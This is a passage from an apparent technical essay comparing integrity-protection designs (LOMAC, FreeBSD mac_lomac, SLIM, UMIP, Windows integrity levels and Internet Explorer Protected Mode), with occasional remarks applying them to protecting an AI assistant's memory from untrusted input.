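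The system logger, `syslogd`, collects messages from programs across the machine and writes them to one log. The log has high integrity so that an intruder can't erase the evidence, but many of the messages come from low-integrity processes. Under the ordinary rules, the first such message would demote the logger, and it could no longer write to the log.

LOMAC exempts `sshd`, the secure shell daemon, from demotion so that administrators can work remotely. LOMAC demotes an ordinary remote login program at its first network read, and every shell the program then starts is low. An administrator who logged in that way could not change a critical configuration file, even as root. `sshd` reads from the network but stays high. It passes the administrator's keystrokes to the shell through a *pseudoterminal*, a software imitation of a keyboard and screen, which LOMAC counts as high. The shell stays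 high because it never reads from the network directly.

The last exception, `lup`, is a file upgrader that Fraser wrote for LOMAC. It copies a low file, such as a downloaded software update, into the high part of the system and logs the copy. Without it, an administrator could not install anything from the internet while LOMAC was running. Fraser writes that administrators would "presumably" check the file by hand first, but the program doesn't require them to.

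Trust exempts a program only from demotion. A trusted program that starts at the low level stays there, so an ordinary user can't run `lup` to overwrite a system file. But if an attacker compromised a trusted program running at the high level, LOMAC would not prevent it from harming anything else at that level. For example, a hostile DHCP server that exploited a bug in `pump` could then replace system programs unrelated to networking.

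In two cases, the exception lets low-level data into the high level even when the trusted program works correctly. A hostile DHCP server can send false settings, and `pump` will save them. Low processes can also use the logger to put text of their choosing into a high file. When the administrator later reads the log, LOMAC doesn't demote the reading process, because the log's label doesn't reflect where the text came from. Biba's theorem that low-level data cannot reach a higher level therefore fails for any path through a trusted program.

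Theodore Lee's partially trusted subjects would have limited the damage from a compromise, because each can change only some kinds of protected record. LOMAC has no compartments and only one level above low, so a program is either fully trusted or not trusted at all. Fraser listed the likely reliance on trusted programs as a drawback of the low-water-mark model. He suggested that Lee's idea might help, and noted that Biba's strict integrity model has the same weakness.

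### Accesses that LOMAC missed

A reference monitor has to check every access, and Fraser acknowledged that LOMAC did not yet do so. The most important gap was *memory-mapping*, in which the kernel, at a process's request, makes a file appear as part of that process's own memory. The process can then change the file with the same instructions it uses to change a variable. These changes involve no system call, so LOMAC's wrappers don't run and can't check them. Linux's ordinary permissions still apply, so an intruder would need root's privileges to alter a system file this way. However, a compromised server with root's privileges was one of the main threats Fraser designed LOMAC to contain.

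He proposed checking a file when a process maps it, on the pessimistic assumption that the process will both read and write it. If LOMAC later demoted the process, it would also withdraw or restrict any mappings that had become dangerous. LOMAC also lacked sufficient controls on shared memory and message queues, which processes use to pass data to each other.

LOMAC was too strict with temporary files. Programs at every level keep these files in a shared directory, /tmp. The path rules could give the files only one level, and Fraser made it low. A compiler running at the high level might write an intermediate file there and be demoted when it read the file back. Fraser reports that programs that depend on temporary files, including the compiler gcc and the text editor emacs, could not run at the high level.

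He considered two solutions. LOMAC could secretly keep a separate /tmp for each level, but users might then wonder why a program couldn't find a file they knew was there. Alternatively, each temporary file could take the level of the process that created it, but LOMAC could then no longer tell a file's level from its path alone, as much of its code did.

LOMAC added no protection within the low level. A compromised mail server could not tamper with the system's programs, but it could shut down the web server or destroy users' files if Linux's ordinary permissions allowed it. Fraser attributed this to the low-water-mark model itself, which separates high from low but not one low program from another. He mentioned an enhancement by the security researcher Steven Lipner that would add divisions within a level, but had not yet explored it.

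### Users' own files

Putting ordinary users' files at the low level probably did the most to make LOMAC tolerable, but it left unprotected the data that most users would have cared about. A virus that arrived by email could not damage the operating system, but it could delete the recipient's documents without breaking any of LOMAC's rules.

Fraser describes the choice as a compromise between protection and compatibility. Making every file high would protect them all from changes by low processes, while making every file low would mean that LOMAC never refused a write. He leaned towards compatibility and drew the boundary roughly where Unix already had one, between root's files and everyone else's. As a result, Unix would already have refused most of the writes that LOMAC refuses an ordinary user.

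Early versions of LOMAC allowed additional levels in order to protect more. One three-level setup worked well on a machine connected to two networks. System files and processes were at the top. The middle level held most users' files and processes, along with the connection to the internal network. The remaining servers and the connection to the outside network were at the bottom. An attack from outside could then no longer reach most of a user's files.

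Email programs and web browsers read from the outside network and dropped to the bottom level, so any file they needed to change had to be at that level too. Users now had files at two levels. A text editor that opened a bottom-level file dropped to that level and could no longer save a middle-level file, so people had to run a separate editor for each level and remember which one to use. Fraser judged that this conflicted with his aim of keeping LOMAC largely invisible, and left the feature out of the later versions.

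This part of LOMAC's history is the closest to assistant memory, because a user's saved notes are her own data and she expects to change them in the same session where she reads her email.

### Speed and ease of use

Fraser measured the cost in speed on version 1.1.0, with its internal error checks turned off. Building a Linux kernel on a 450 MHz computer took 278.05 seconds with LOMAC and 269.61 without, an increase of 3.1%. A web server showed no slowdown larger than the normal variation between runs. Tests that repeated a single operation thousands of times gave a wider range of results:

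| Operation | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Starting a new program in place of the current one | 16.4% |
| Switching between two processes that share a pipe | 16.4% |
| Sending data through a pipe | 11.0% |
| Copying a file in pieces of 256 bytes | 9.5% |
| Copying a file in pieces of 4,096 bytes | 2.8% |

Much of this slowdown came from LOMAC's simple implementation, which looked up a file's level again every time a process opened it. Common directories such as /bin required 25 text comparisons per lookup, and Fraser had not yet tried to optimise the code. Speed therefore seems a minor objection to low-water-mark, and the kernel build is the better guide to what a user would notice.

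There is much less evidence on ease of use. Fraser acknowledges that nobody had done a formal usability study and offers an anecdote instead. The chief scientist of NAI Labs ran LOMAC on his Linux workstation, but had to turn it off in late January 2001 while Fraser fixed a serious bug. Fraser reinstalled it on the evening of January 31 and forgot to tell him. The chief scientist didn't know it was running again until Fraser happened to mention it 11 days later.

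He was one very experienced user, and he used the machine only lightly during those days. The anecdote is still believable, because the design gives an ordinary user few occasions to notice LOMAC. Her shell is demoted to the low level when she logs in and cannot be demoted further, so she will almost never see a program lose its rights halfway through a task.

The administrator's root shell, by contrast, starts at a high level and can be demoted at any moment. Most of the features that Fraser had to repair or make exceptions for involve high-level processes. An assistant session that starts with the right to change memory and loses it after reading a newsletter is more like the administrator's shell than the chief scientist's, so the 11 days are weak evidence of how people would react to that loss.

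Fraser does not report testing LOMAC against real attacks. The argument that it would contain them is based on its rules and on how completely the wrappers enforced those rules.

### FreeBSD's version

Brian Feldman and Fraser ported LOMAC to FreeBSD, another free Unix-like system, in 2001, with funding from the US defence research agency DARPA. The port dealt with several of the gaps. FreeBSD's *LOMAC* manual page lists virtual memory among the things the module controls, but also notes that a bug could still crash the kernel under load and that few people had tested the software.

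The port's table of paths, in source code published by FreeBSD (2001), adds a third kind of entry besides high and low, which gives files in /tmp the level of the process concerned. This is the second of Fraser's two solutions. The table also narrows the exception for the DHCP client, which can read from the network without being demoted but is still demoted if it reads low files. Users' home directories, mail and network drives are low. A CD-ROM is high, presumably because someone has to insert the disc by hand.

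A second rewrite, `mac_lomac`, replaced this port and first appeared in FreeBSD 5.0 in 2003. It uses a general framework, which Watson describes, instead of wrappers. The framework calls security modules from about 250 points inside the kernel. When a process writes to a file, the kernel holds a lock on the file through the check and the write, so nothing can change the file's label in between.

The current manual page, FreeBSD's *mac_lomac*, replaces the two levels with grades from 0 to 65,535, the same scale that the Biba module uses. A file or other object normally has one grade. A process has an active grade and a range of grades that it may move between, so a process labelled 10(5-10) is at grade 10 and may lower itself as far as 5. Two rules govern what it can do:

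- **Write:** a process may modify an object only if the top of its range is at least as high as the object's grade.
- **Demotion:** if a process reads an object whose grade is lower than its own active grade, its active grade and the top of its range both fall to the object's grade. The bottom of the range falls too if necessary.

If the process labelled 10(5-10) reads a file at grade 7, it becomes 7(5-7) and can no longer write to anything above 7. If it then reads a file at grade 3, it becomes 3(3-3). For an ordinary process, this is Biba's low-water-mark model with more levels.

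Whether a read demotes a process depends on its active grade, while its permission to write depends on the top of its range. A process labelled 2(2-10) can therefore read a file at grade 2 without being demoted and still write to a file at grade 10, which makes it very close to one of Lee's partially trusted subjects. The range lets an administrator trust a program within limits, which the Linux version did not allow, but someone must still judge the program trustworthy.

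The manual page also covers two of the older problems. A directory can carry an additional grade that new files in it inherit. When `mac_lomac` demotes a process, it can also withdraw the process's access to shared memory-mapped files, depending on the system's configuration. As in the Biba module, an "equal" label grants exemptions, for instance to let an administrator change other labels.

Other programmers reimplemented the module as LOMAC LSM, for the security interface that Linux later adopted. *WinLomac*, a thesis at Iowa State University, applies the low-water-mark model to Windows 2000.

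The framework underneath `mac_lomac` is more widely used than the policy itself. FreeBSD has included the framework in its standard kernel since 2009, and Apple built on it for iOS and OS X. But Watson observes that no single policy became dominant, and that companies often wrote their own. FreeBSD 15.0 still documents `mac_lomac`, but administrators have to enable it.

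## Programs that lose their own write access, and later repairs

Suppose an administrator runs a program at LOMAC's high level to update a configuration file, and the program goes through these steps:

1. It opens the file for writing and empties it. LOMAC allows this, because the program and the file are both high.
2. It writes the first half of the new settings.
3. It reads some further settings from a file in a low directory. LOMAC allows the read and demotes the program.
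4. It tries to write the second half. LOMAC now sees a low process writing to a high file and returns an error.

This is *self-revocation*, in which a program loses write access it still needs because of something it read. Biba warned of it when he rejected the low-water-mark policy. The policy kept low-level data out of the configuration file, as intended, but the file is now half-written and the machine may not start properly. If the program had read the low-level file before writing anything, the configuration file would be empty.

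Programs handle this badly because Unix normally checks permissions when a program opens a file and doesn't check them again at each write, so programmers expect any refusal to come when the file is opened. Stony Brook University describes the resulting failures as unexpected and says applications weren't written to handle them. In Fraser's published LOMAC code, the wrapper for opening a file checks levels only if the call would create or empty the file, and the wrappers for writing check other changes. Even a process that is already low can therefore open an existing high file for writing, if Linux's own permissions allow it, and get an error only when it writes.

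### Processes joined by a pipe

Self-revocation can also break a command that changes no files at all. Unix users often connect programs with a pipe, which passes one program's output to the next. In the command `ps auxw | less`, `ps` lists the running processes and `less` displays the list a page at a time. Fraser often ran this command at the high level on early LOMAC prototypes and saw no list:

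1. Both programs started high, and so did the pipe between them.
2. `ps` read from /proc, a directory where the kernel presents information about processes as files. Some of those files were low, so LOMAC demoted `ps`.
3. `ps` tried to send its list through the pipe. LOMAC refused, because a low process may not write to a high object.
4. `less` received nothing and had nothing to display.

Fraser presented a repair at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2000. Unix already puts the processes that a shell starts for one command into a *process group*, and the repair made LOMAC treat the whole group as a single subject. When `ps` read a low-integrity file, LOMAC demoted `ps` and `less` together. It no longer checked reads and writes on the pipe, but allowed only members of the group to use it. The list then reached `less`, and LOMAC had already demoted every process that could receive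 it.

The repair takes rights away from processes that haven't read any low-integrity data themselves. This doesn't matter for `less`, which only displays text. But if the last program in the pipeline needed to save the list in a high-integrity file, LOMAC would still block the write. Any repair that kept Biba's guarantee would have to block it too, since the list contains low-integrity data.

Process groups also didn't always match the way programs used pipes, so the repair worked for pipelines that a shell set up but caused trouble with some cron jobs, which the system runs on a schedule. By September 2000 Fraser was trying a version that gave each pipe its own level. Another developer had suggested leaving pipes out of the policy, because demotion would otherwise spread from process to process along a pipeline. Fraser thought Unix programs used pipes too often for LOMAC to ignore them.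 In both of his versions, a process that receives low data through a pipe becomes low.

### Taking back access that is already open

The same developer argued that a demoted process should quickly lose its access to high-integrity files it already had open. Fraser replied that LOMAC needed no separate mechanism because it compares levels at every access, which takes very little time. That works for ordinary writes but not for memory-mapped files, which a process can change without a system call.

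FreeBSD's `mac_lomac` has four settings that control how it withdraws such mappings. One involves *copy-on-write*, in which a process that changes a shared page of memory gets a private copy of the page. This protects the file, but the program may carry on without knowing that its changes never reached the file, whereas an error partway through a job would at least be visible.

IBM programmers tried a more thorough approach in the Simple Linux Integrity Module, or SLIM, which has three integrity levels: system, user and untrusted. When SLIM demotes a process, the code in *SLIM main patch* (Hall, 2006) goes through the process's open files and removes write permission from each ordinary file above the process's new level. It also makes shared mappings of such files read-only.

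In *Re* (2006), the kernel developer Alan Cox objected that this still left gaps. Processes can pass data through shared memory as well as open files, and the kernel may already have approved a write that is unfinished when the demotion happens. He thought Linux needed a general operation for revoking access, which it didn't have.

IBM then combined demotion with refusal. In *Re*, a later message to the kernel mailing list, Zohar (2007) explained that SLIM would revoke access only where it could do so safely. Otherwise, it would refuse the read or program launch that would have caused the demotion. Zohar called such a refusal "secure, but possibly visible/annoying to the user" and reported that it happened in only a few cases in testing. Zohar gave no count, and the system's developers did the testing.

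Hall reports that most programs running under SLIM settled at one level. The Firefox browser and the Evolution mail program became untrusted almost immediately, which was appropriate because they handle untrusted data anyway. The printing system CUPS and IBM's Notes worked badly because SLIM demoted them well into their start-up, so IBM made them start as untrusted. Shells tended to drop to lower levels over time, so IBM had users open a new shell when they needed one and displayed the current level in the window title.

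SLIM also needed exemptions, called guards. Seven programs on Hall's machine were limited guards, which could keep their level after reading less trusted data. They included the remote login service, the software installer and the program that draws windows on the screen. Two other programs, including one for changing passwords, were unlimited guards, which could let a less trusted process gain a higher level.

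### Listing the needed access in advance

*Usable Mandatory Integrity Protection for Operating Systems* (Li, Mao and Chen, 2007) focuses mainly on exemptions. Its system, UMIP, is another Linux security module with a high and a low level. UMIP demotes a high process that receives network traffic, reads a possibly contaminated file, or takes data from a pipe, shared memory or a similar channel that a low process has written to. It restricts reading only for low processes, which may not read confidential system files such as the one that stores encrypted passwords.

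In place of LOMAC's blanket exemption for trusted programs, UMIP has three narrower ones, each for one kind of input:

| Exemption | Input that no longer causes demotion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Remote administration point | Network traffic | The remote login service `sshd` |
| Local service point | Data from low processes on the same machine | The program that draws windows |
| File processing program | Low files | The text editor `vim` |

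UMIP still demotes `sshd` if it reads a low-integrity file, so an attacker has fewer ways to influence it while it is high-integrity. The exemption for `vim` deals with a problem Fraser met in LOMAC's three-level version, where people needed a separate editor for each level. But the exemption also lets someone open a stranger's file in `vim` and save the text as a high-integrity file. A malicious file that exploited a bug in `vim` could also take over a high-integrity process.

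Li and colleagues' other kind of exception deals directly with self-revocation. UMIP still demotes the program, but lets it keep a few privileges that the administrator approved in advance. For example, an FTP server, which transfers files over a network, drops to low integrity as soon as a remote user connects. It still has to check the user's password and record the transfer in a protected log. UMIP's policy therefore lets the demoted server read the password file and write to the log, but not replace system programs.

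A program gets the privileges on the list only if a high process launches it. An FTP server launched this way keeps its privileges after demotion. If an attacker takes over the server and starts a shell, the shell has none of the server's special privileges, but malicious code running inside the server itself can still use them.

Some low-integrity programs need to launch a privileged helper. The mail server `sendmail`, for example, passes messages to `procmail`, which writes them into users' mailboxes. An administrator can approve this pair so that `procmail` gets its privileges when `sendmail` launches it.

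UMIP lets some low processes write to protected files, so it also has to track which files may hold bad contents. It uses the existing Unix permissions to determine whether a file needs protection, and a spare permission bit to record whether a low process has written to it. A mail file, for example, can be both protected and contaminated. Low processes without an exception still can't change it, and UMIP demotes any high process that reads it, unless that process is exempt. Someone working at the high level can clear the bit with a special utility.

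Unlike LOMAC, UMIP would normally demote a process that reads text written by strangers in a protected log. But the example policy exempts `vim` and `cat`, which an administrator would probably use to read a log.

UMIP can also protect users' files, which LOMAC left at low integrity. By default, a low-integrity process may not change a user's file unless the file's permissions let everyone on the machine write to it. A browser therefore needs an exception before it can save a download. The user can set aside one directory for files from the network, or the administrator can open the user's whole home directory to that user's low-integrity processes. If the whole directory is open, the user will hardly notice UMIP, but an attack through the browser could damage any of the user's documents.

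Li and colleagues ran UMIP on a server that their research group used for several months. Their policy named 17 programs. Four of them kept their level after certain kinds of input, and the other 13 had privileges that survived demotion. For the security tests, the researchers gave the attacker a shell with root's privileges and tried three attacks:

- **Installing a rootkit,** which is software that hides an intruder and keeps a way back in. Two different rootkits installed successfully without UMIP, and both failed with it.
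- **Stealing the password file.** The attacker could email the file out without UMIP. With UMIP running, the system refused to let the mail program read it.
- **Changing a user's web pages.** UMIP blocked changes to existing pages and the creation of new ones.

UMIP added about 3% to the running time of a general set of speed tests. The basic read and write operations slowed by 18% and 16%, the largest slowdowns in the tests.

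These results are good evidence that low-water-mark can contain an intruder who already has root's privileges. Fraser had argued this from LOMAC's rules but hadn't reported an attack test. The results are weaker evidence about self-revocation, because Li and colleagues didn't count how often demotion interrupted work. Servers are also a favourable case, because an FTP server uses the same few files every day and an administrator can list them in advance, whereas a person at a desktop may want to change almost anything after reading a web page.

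Sun, Sekar and colleagues (2008), in *Practical proactive integrity preservation*, thought information-flow rules had failed on desktops partly because strict rules break existing applications, and partly because somebody had to label a huge number of files. Their approach separates a file's integrity label from the rules about access to it, so the system can respond differently when different high-integrity programs try to read the same low-integrity file. Their prototype on a Linux desktop left most applications working normally and stopped a variety of malware.

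### Refusing the read before it does damage

*Towards more usable information flow policies for contemporary operating systems* (Sze, Mital and Sekar, 2014) addresses self-revocation with a module called Self-revocation Free Downgrading. The module lets a process drop to a lower integrity level to open a low-integrity file, unless the drop would cut off access the process is using. In that case, the module blocks the process from opening the file.

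In the simplest case, the condition for allowing a read follows from Biba's rules. Let W be the set of objects that a process s has open for writing, all at or below level(s). After reading an object o, s can keep writing to everything in W only if level(w) ≤ level(o) for every w in W. If any object in W ranks above o, the system should refuse the read.

In the configuration example, the program has a high file open when it asks to read the low one. The module refuses at step 3, so the program stays high and can finish writing the high file. It doesn't get the extra settings, but the error occurs when it tries to open a file, which is when programmers expect errors.

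Stony Brook University says the module follows the actual flow of information between processes, so it doesn't depend on process groups. It can therefore also handle sockets, which programs use to communicate on one machine or across a network. Fraser's repair covered only pipes within a process group.

This repair protects only access that the process already has open. Suppose an administrator reads a low-integrity file in a high-integrity shell and then decides to edit a system setting. The shell had no high-integrity file open during the read, so the module allows the read and demotes the shell. The later edit then fails. An assistant that saves each memory with a separate request would have the same problem after reading a newsletter, because it holds nothing open between requests.

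### Which programs suit which repair

Refusing a low-integrity read at the outset is best for a program that is partway through important work and can manage without the file. An installer that is replacing system files should finish before it reads anything that would demote it. The same rule would make a browser or mail program useless, since these programs have to read strangers' data.

Demotion is better for browsers and mail programs, provided that what they write can also be low-integrity. It also works better early than late. CUPS and Notes failed because they had begun to rely on rights that SLIM then removed, and starting them at the low level avoided the problem. FreeBSD's module similarly lets a program file carry a second label that makes the program start at a lower level but keep the ability to rise later. But raising the program after it has read low-integrity data would require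 somebody to trust it with that data.

A program needs an exemption if its purpose is to carry low-integrity data to a higher level. Exempting it means trusting it to handle bad input correctly, and Biba's ring policy relies on the same trust, according to Purdue University. This trust is reasonable for SLIM's software installer because it checks the digital signature on a downloaded package before installing it. It is less reasonable for a large program that handles many kinds of input, because a single bug could let an attacker in.

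Developers can sometimes divide such a program so that less of it needs an exemption. David Safford of IBM suggested this for the remote login program `ssh`, to keep its private key secret, in the mailing-list discussion of *SLIM*, the module's draft documentation (Hall, 2006). A small trusted program would do the calculation that needs the key, while a larger untrusted one handled most of the data from the network. The same division can protect integrity if the small program checks each request before changing anything. This requires rewriting the application, whereas LOMAC and SLIM were designed to run existing programs unmodified.

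## Windows integrity levels and Internet Explorer's Protected Mode

Windows Vista, released in 2006, avoids self-revocation by giving each process an integrity level when it starts and keeping it at that level whatever it reads. A program that handles strangers' data therefore has to start at a low level, and its developers usually have to redesign it to work at that level. Microsoft did this for Internet Explorer 7 and called the result Protected Mode.

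Windows had long decided access by user account, so any program a person ran, including a browser that an attacker had taken over, could normally change whatever that person could change. Microsoft's *What is the Windows Integrity Mechanism?* explains that integrity levels let Windows restrict a less trustworthy program more than other programs run by the same person. Microsoft calls the scheme Mandatory Integrity Control. Like Fraser with LOMAC, Microsoft wanted existing programs to keep working and didn't want users or administrators to have to configure anything.

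### Levels and labels

Microsoft's *Windows Integrity Mechanism Design* describes four main levels and a rarely used fifth, "untrusted", for anonymous access.

| Level | Number | Typical processes |
|---|---|---|
| System | 16,384 | Windows services |
| High | 12,288 | Programs running with administrator's rights |
| Medium | 8,192 | Most programs that a user starts |
| Low | 4,096 | Internet Explorer in Protected Mode |

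The gaps between the numbers leave room for levels in between. A screen reader, for example, may run slightly above medium.

Windows stores a process's integrity level in its *access token*, a kernel record that also holds the user's identity and groups. An administrator gets two tokens at login, one medium and one high. Almost everything she runs uses the medium token, and Windows prompts her for consent before it starts a program with the high one.

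Windows stores an object's level in a *mandatory label*, separate from the access list that controls what each user may do. A process with sufficient rights over an object can change the object's label, but normally can't set it above the process's own level.

Most files have no label, and Windows treats them as medium-integrity. This default spared Microsoft from labelling a huge number of files, a task that Sun, Sekar and colleagues thought had helped keep information-flow rules off desktops. When someone upgraded a computer to Vista, all its existing documents were immediately protected from low-integrity processes.

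Files that a high process creates also have no label, so they count as medium. Microsoft chose this because administrators can switch off the feature that gives them two tokens. While it is off, everything an administrator runs is high. If the documents she created then were also high, she couldn't open them from medium programs after switching the feature back on.

Windows therefore relies mainly on ordinary access lists to protect system files from medium programs. One exception is the root folder of the system drive, where files that administrators create inherit a high label. For most files, the integrity levels restrict only low processes.

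A low process needs to be able to reopen its own temporary files, so Windows explicitly labels whatever it creates as low.

### When a process asks to write

Suppose an attacker has taken over a low browser process and tries to change a letter in the user's Documents folder:

1. The process asks the kernel to open the letter for writing.
2. The kernel compares the level in the process's token with the letter's label. The letter has no label, so it counts as medium.
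3. The default policy is no write up. The process is low and the letter is medium, so the kernel rules out writing.
4. The kernel consults the access list for whatever access the integrity check has left available. The list gives the user full control of the letter, but this can't restore the right to write.

Russinovich confirms in *Inside Windows Vista User Account Control* that the integrity check comes first and that a write must pass both checks.

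A label can also carry two optional restrictions. *No read up* stops lower-integrity processes from reading an object, and *no execute up* stops them from executing it. By default, Windows applies *no read up* to processes, so that a low-integrity program can't read passwords from a higher-integrity program's memory, but not to files. Developers can use *no execute up* to control which programs may start or connect to a shared software component.

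Windows checks integrity levels when a process opens a file, whereas LOMAC checks them at each write. A running process's level can't fall, so a process that has opened a file for writing won't lose that access by reading something else.

Integrity levels also apply to the messages that Windows programs send to each other's windows. Before Vista, malicious code could control a more privileged program by sending it false keystrokes and mouse clicks. *User Interface Privilege Isolation* now blocks most messages from a lower-integrity process to a higher-integrity one. The lower process can still request the text in the higher process's window, but can't change it. Windows drops blocked messages but reports success to the sender.

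This protection has gaps. Programs at all levels share the clipboard, and a lower-integrity program can draw over a higher-integrity program's window. Accessibility tools may need to control other programs, so Windows exempts them if they have a valid digital signature and are in a folder that only administrators can change.

### Levels fixed at launch

A new process normally inherits the integrity level of the process that started it, but a program file labelled low runs at low integrity. In Microsoft's example, a user at a medium-integrity command prompt runs `lowcalc.exe`, which is labelled low. The calculator runs at low integrity and the command prompt stays at medium.

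Microsoft states the rule as a minimum:

level(new process) = min(level(parent process), level(program file))

This resembles Biba's low-water-mark rule for reading, but Windows applies it only once, to the new process. Taken literally, the formula would keep most administrative programs from running at high integrity, because their files have no label and Windows treats them as medium. Steve Riley of Microsoft describes a more plausible version in *Mandatory integrity control in Windows Vista*. In his version, a new process gets its user's level unless the program file is low.

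Reading data does not change a running process's integrity level. If a text editor running at medium integrity opens a low-integrity file, it stays at medium and can save what it read into the user's documents. If the file exploits a bug in the editor, the attacker gains the editor's medium-integrity rights.

Microsoft acknowledges that many attacks work this way. Its design assumes that programs handling untrusted data either run at a lower integrity level or check the data before using it, but Windows enforces neither. A program can lower the level of one of its threads, which are separate strands of work inside a process. But this gives little protection, because threads in a process share memory and a low thread can interfere with a higher one.

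The ring policy is the closest of Biba's policies to the Windows design, since both keep levels fixed and restrict only writes. Biba's theorem therefore does not hold for either one.

Many descriptions simply call the scheme "Biba". Redmond's *Windows Insider* (2007), a magazine column, presents it as an application of the Biba model, and Riley calls it "a form of the Biba model". Both descriptions are misleading if readers take "Biba" to mean strict integrity, which Young says they usually do.

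Riley also writes that highly trusted subjects "can't be forced to rely on data of lower degrees", but Windows does not enforce this. When readers questioned him, he agreed that Vista had no rule against reading down. He thought such a rule would be impractical because a medium-integrity user could never read anything that Protected Mode had saved. He also described the missing rule as more of a privacy control, but its purpose is to protect trusted programs from bad input. Microsoft's overview more carefully states that Vista does not try to implement any of the earlier models.

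The overview also argues against low-water-mark because a high process may have many files open when it reads something low, and closing them all would seriously disrupt it. The textbook chapter *Multilevel Security* makes a similar point about systems that change levels when a process reads, and describes fully taking back access as "generally unsolvable in modern operating systems".

Microsoft's other reason is that once a process is demoted, other low-integrity processes could tamper with it and use the high-integrity files it still has open. LOMAC's check at every write would stop most of this, but Windows checks only when a process opens a file.

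### The saved email attachment

In Riley's example, a user saves an email attachment, and Windows labels it low integrity because it came from the internet. If she runs it, the new process also has low integrity and can't change her documents.

Microsoft's design page does not support the first step. A new file's label depends on the process that creates it, the folder it is in, and any label the process requests, not on where the contents came from. An ordinary email program runs at medium integrity, so an attachment it saves to an ordinary folder has no label and counts as medium. If the user runs the attachment, it starts at medium and can change her documents.

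Riley's account would be correct if the email program ran at low integrity, asked for a low label, or saved the file in a folder whose files inherit a low label. But Microsoft's *How the Integrity Mechanism Is Implemented in Windows Vista* does not include labelling attachments in its list of the system's uses of integrity levels. Riley wrote before Vista's release and mentions several late changes to the design, so he may have been describing a planned feature that Microsoft later dropped.

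An assistant's memory would have the same gap under this rule, because a note would get the integrity level of the session that saved it, regardless of what that session had read.

### Starting low

Microsoft designed Protected Mode to limit the damage an attacker could do after taking over the browser. Complete isolation would have been safer, but people expect to upload photographs to websites and open PDF files from them.

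When a user starts Internet Explorer, a medium-integrity process runs first. According to Helge Klein's *Internet Explorer in Protected Mode*, this process checks that the browser's low-integrity folders exist and are labeled correctly, and creates or relabels them if necessary. A low-integrity process couldn't do this because it can't create folders in medium-integrity locations. The medium process also checks which security rules apply to the web address, then starts a low process to connect to the site and display the page.

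In Protected Mode, Internet Explorer runs at low integrity before it reads anything from the web. IBM's programmers had made the printing system CUPS start at low integrity for a similar reason, and a designer could do the same with the part of an assistant that browses. Add-ons, such as toolbars and the Flash player, run inside the browser's process, so an attacker who exploits a bug in one of them also gets only low-integrity rights.

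In Protected Mode, Internet Explorer saves images, cookies and browsing history in low-integrity folders. It has a second set of these stores at medium integrity for sites that it opens outside Protected Mode. Friedman explains in *Protected Mode in Vista IE7* that the browser doesn't read the low stores when it runs outside Protected Mode. Windows would allow those reads, so Internet Explorer adds a limited rule against reading down that the operating system lacks. The two modes do share the user's list of favourite sites.

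Other programs also had to deal with the separate stores. In Microsoft's *Writing Files from Low-Integrity Processes* (2010), Eric Lawrence describes writing a program to list the contents of both caches, the browser's stores of saved web files. The program used a medium-integrity process for one cache and a low-integrity process for the other, and he wanted both lists in the same folder. The low process couldn't create a file there, so the medium process created an empty one, labeled it low, and passed its name to the low process. The low process could then write to that file without gaining write access to the rest of the folder.

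### Redirected writes

Many browser add-ons written before Vista relied on being able to save files anywhere the user could. Protected Mode includes a compatibility layer that redirects some of these writes to low-integrity folders.

Suppose an old add-on tries to add a line to a file in the user's Documents folder. The layer first copies the file to a low folder called "Virtualized" and adds the line to the copy. When the add-on reads the file again, the layer gives it the copy. The add-on works normally and the original file doesn't change. For some sensitive locations, such as the user's main cookie folder, the layer doesn't redirect the write and the add-on gets an error.

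Redirection can confuse users, as Mark Russinovich describes in Microsoft's *The Case of the Phantom Desktop Files*. When his wife was attaching files to an email in Internet Explorer, the browser's file window listed pictures on her desktop that weren't actually there. Russinovich found them in the Virtualized folder with a monitoring program he had written, and they used the browser's file window to move the pictures to her photo library. A reader replied that a third-party PDF printer had caused the opposite problem, with documents missing from the folder where the reader expected them.

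Redirection prevents damage and avoids an error message, but the user may not learn that her file is somewhere else until she looks for it. FreeBSD's copy-on-write setting for demoted processes has a similar drawback.

### Asking the broker to save a file

Suppose the user now wants to save a picture from the news site in her Pictures folder. The browser runs at low integrity and the folder is at medium, so the browser can't write there. It has to send a request to a *broker*, a separate process at a higher level that performs selected actions for low-integrity processes after checking each request.

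Marc Silbey and Peter Brundrett of Microsoft explain how an add-on can save a file this way in an article that Digital Detective hosts:

1. The add-on saves a temporary copy of the file in a low folder.
2. It asks the browser's medium broker to display a "Save As" window.
3. The user chooses a folder and confirms, or cancels.
4. If she confirms, the add-on asks the broker to complete the save, and the broker copies the temporary file to the chosen folder.

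The window belongs to the broker, and Windows blocks most messages from low-integrity processes to medium-integrity ones, so malicious code in the browser can't confirm the save by sending the window a fake click. The sample code in Microsoft's *Introduction to the Protected Mode API* completes the save only if the user has confirmed it. To do this, it uses a reference to that particular request, which the program shouldn't reuse.

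The broker does a job similar to `lup`, LOMAC's file upgrader. A medium process creates the final copy in an ordinary folder, so Windows treats the copy as medium even though its contents came from the web. If the copy is a program, it starts at medium when the user runs it. The user approved the save and chose the location, but may not know whether the contents are safe.

A second broker handles actions that need administrator rights, such as installing an add-on, and Friedman says it always asks for consent. The medium broker asks for consent before most of its actions.

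Companies that make add-ons can also supply their own brokers. A setting for each one tells Protected Mode what to do when an add-on tries to start it:

| Setting | What Protected Mode does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Refuses to start the broker |
| 1 | Starts it at low without asking |
| 2 | Asks the user, and starts it at medium if she agrees |
| 3 | Starts it at medium without asking |

A broker with setting 3 is much like a LOMAC trusted program, because it takes requests from a low process but keeps its higher level. In Microsoft's *Understanding the Protected Mode Elevation Dialog*, Lawrence warns that the process making the request may be malicious code trying to escape Protected Mode. A broker must therefore sanitize any data it receives and confirm sensitive actions with the user. Protected Mode can't ensure that a third-party broker does this properly, so each new broker is another program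 whose bugs could give an attacker medium rights.

Asking the user did not always work well either. Setting 2 was the default, so if an add-on's installer failed to register its broker, the user saw a permission request each time the add-on tried to start the broker. For Flash, this could happen on every page that used it. Lawrence writes that average users and most advanced ones had no idea what a broker was, and might click either button just to dismiss the request.

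The window had a box for hiding future requests, but it worked only if the user clicked "Allow". Microsoft decided against a permanent refusal because it could break the add-on and leave the user no obvious way to repair it. A user who wanted to keep the add-on but stop the requests could reinstall it or give its broker permanent permission. Her consent is therefore weak evidence that she judged the action safe.

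The "Save As" window is a better way to ask, because the user has just decided to save a file and is choosing where to put it.

### Sites outside Protected Mode

Internet Explorer sorts web addresses into security zones, and each zone has its own setting for Protected Mode. In version 7, Protected Mode was on by default for the general internet, restricted sites, and the intranet (an organisation's internal sites). Softpedia's *ON or OFF?* (2007) reports that it was off for trusted sites and the zone covering the user's own computer.

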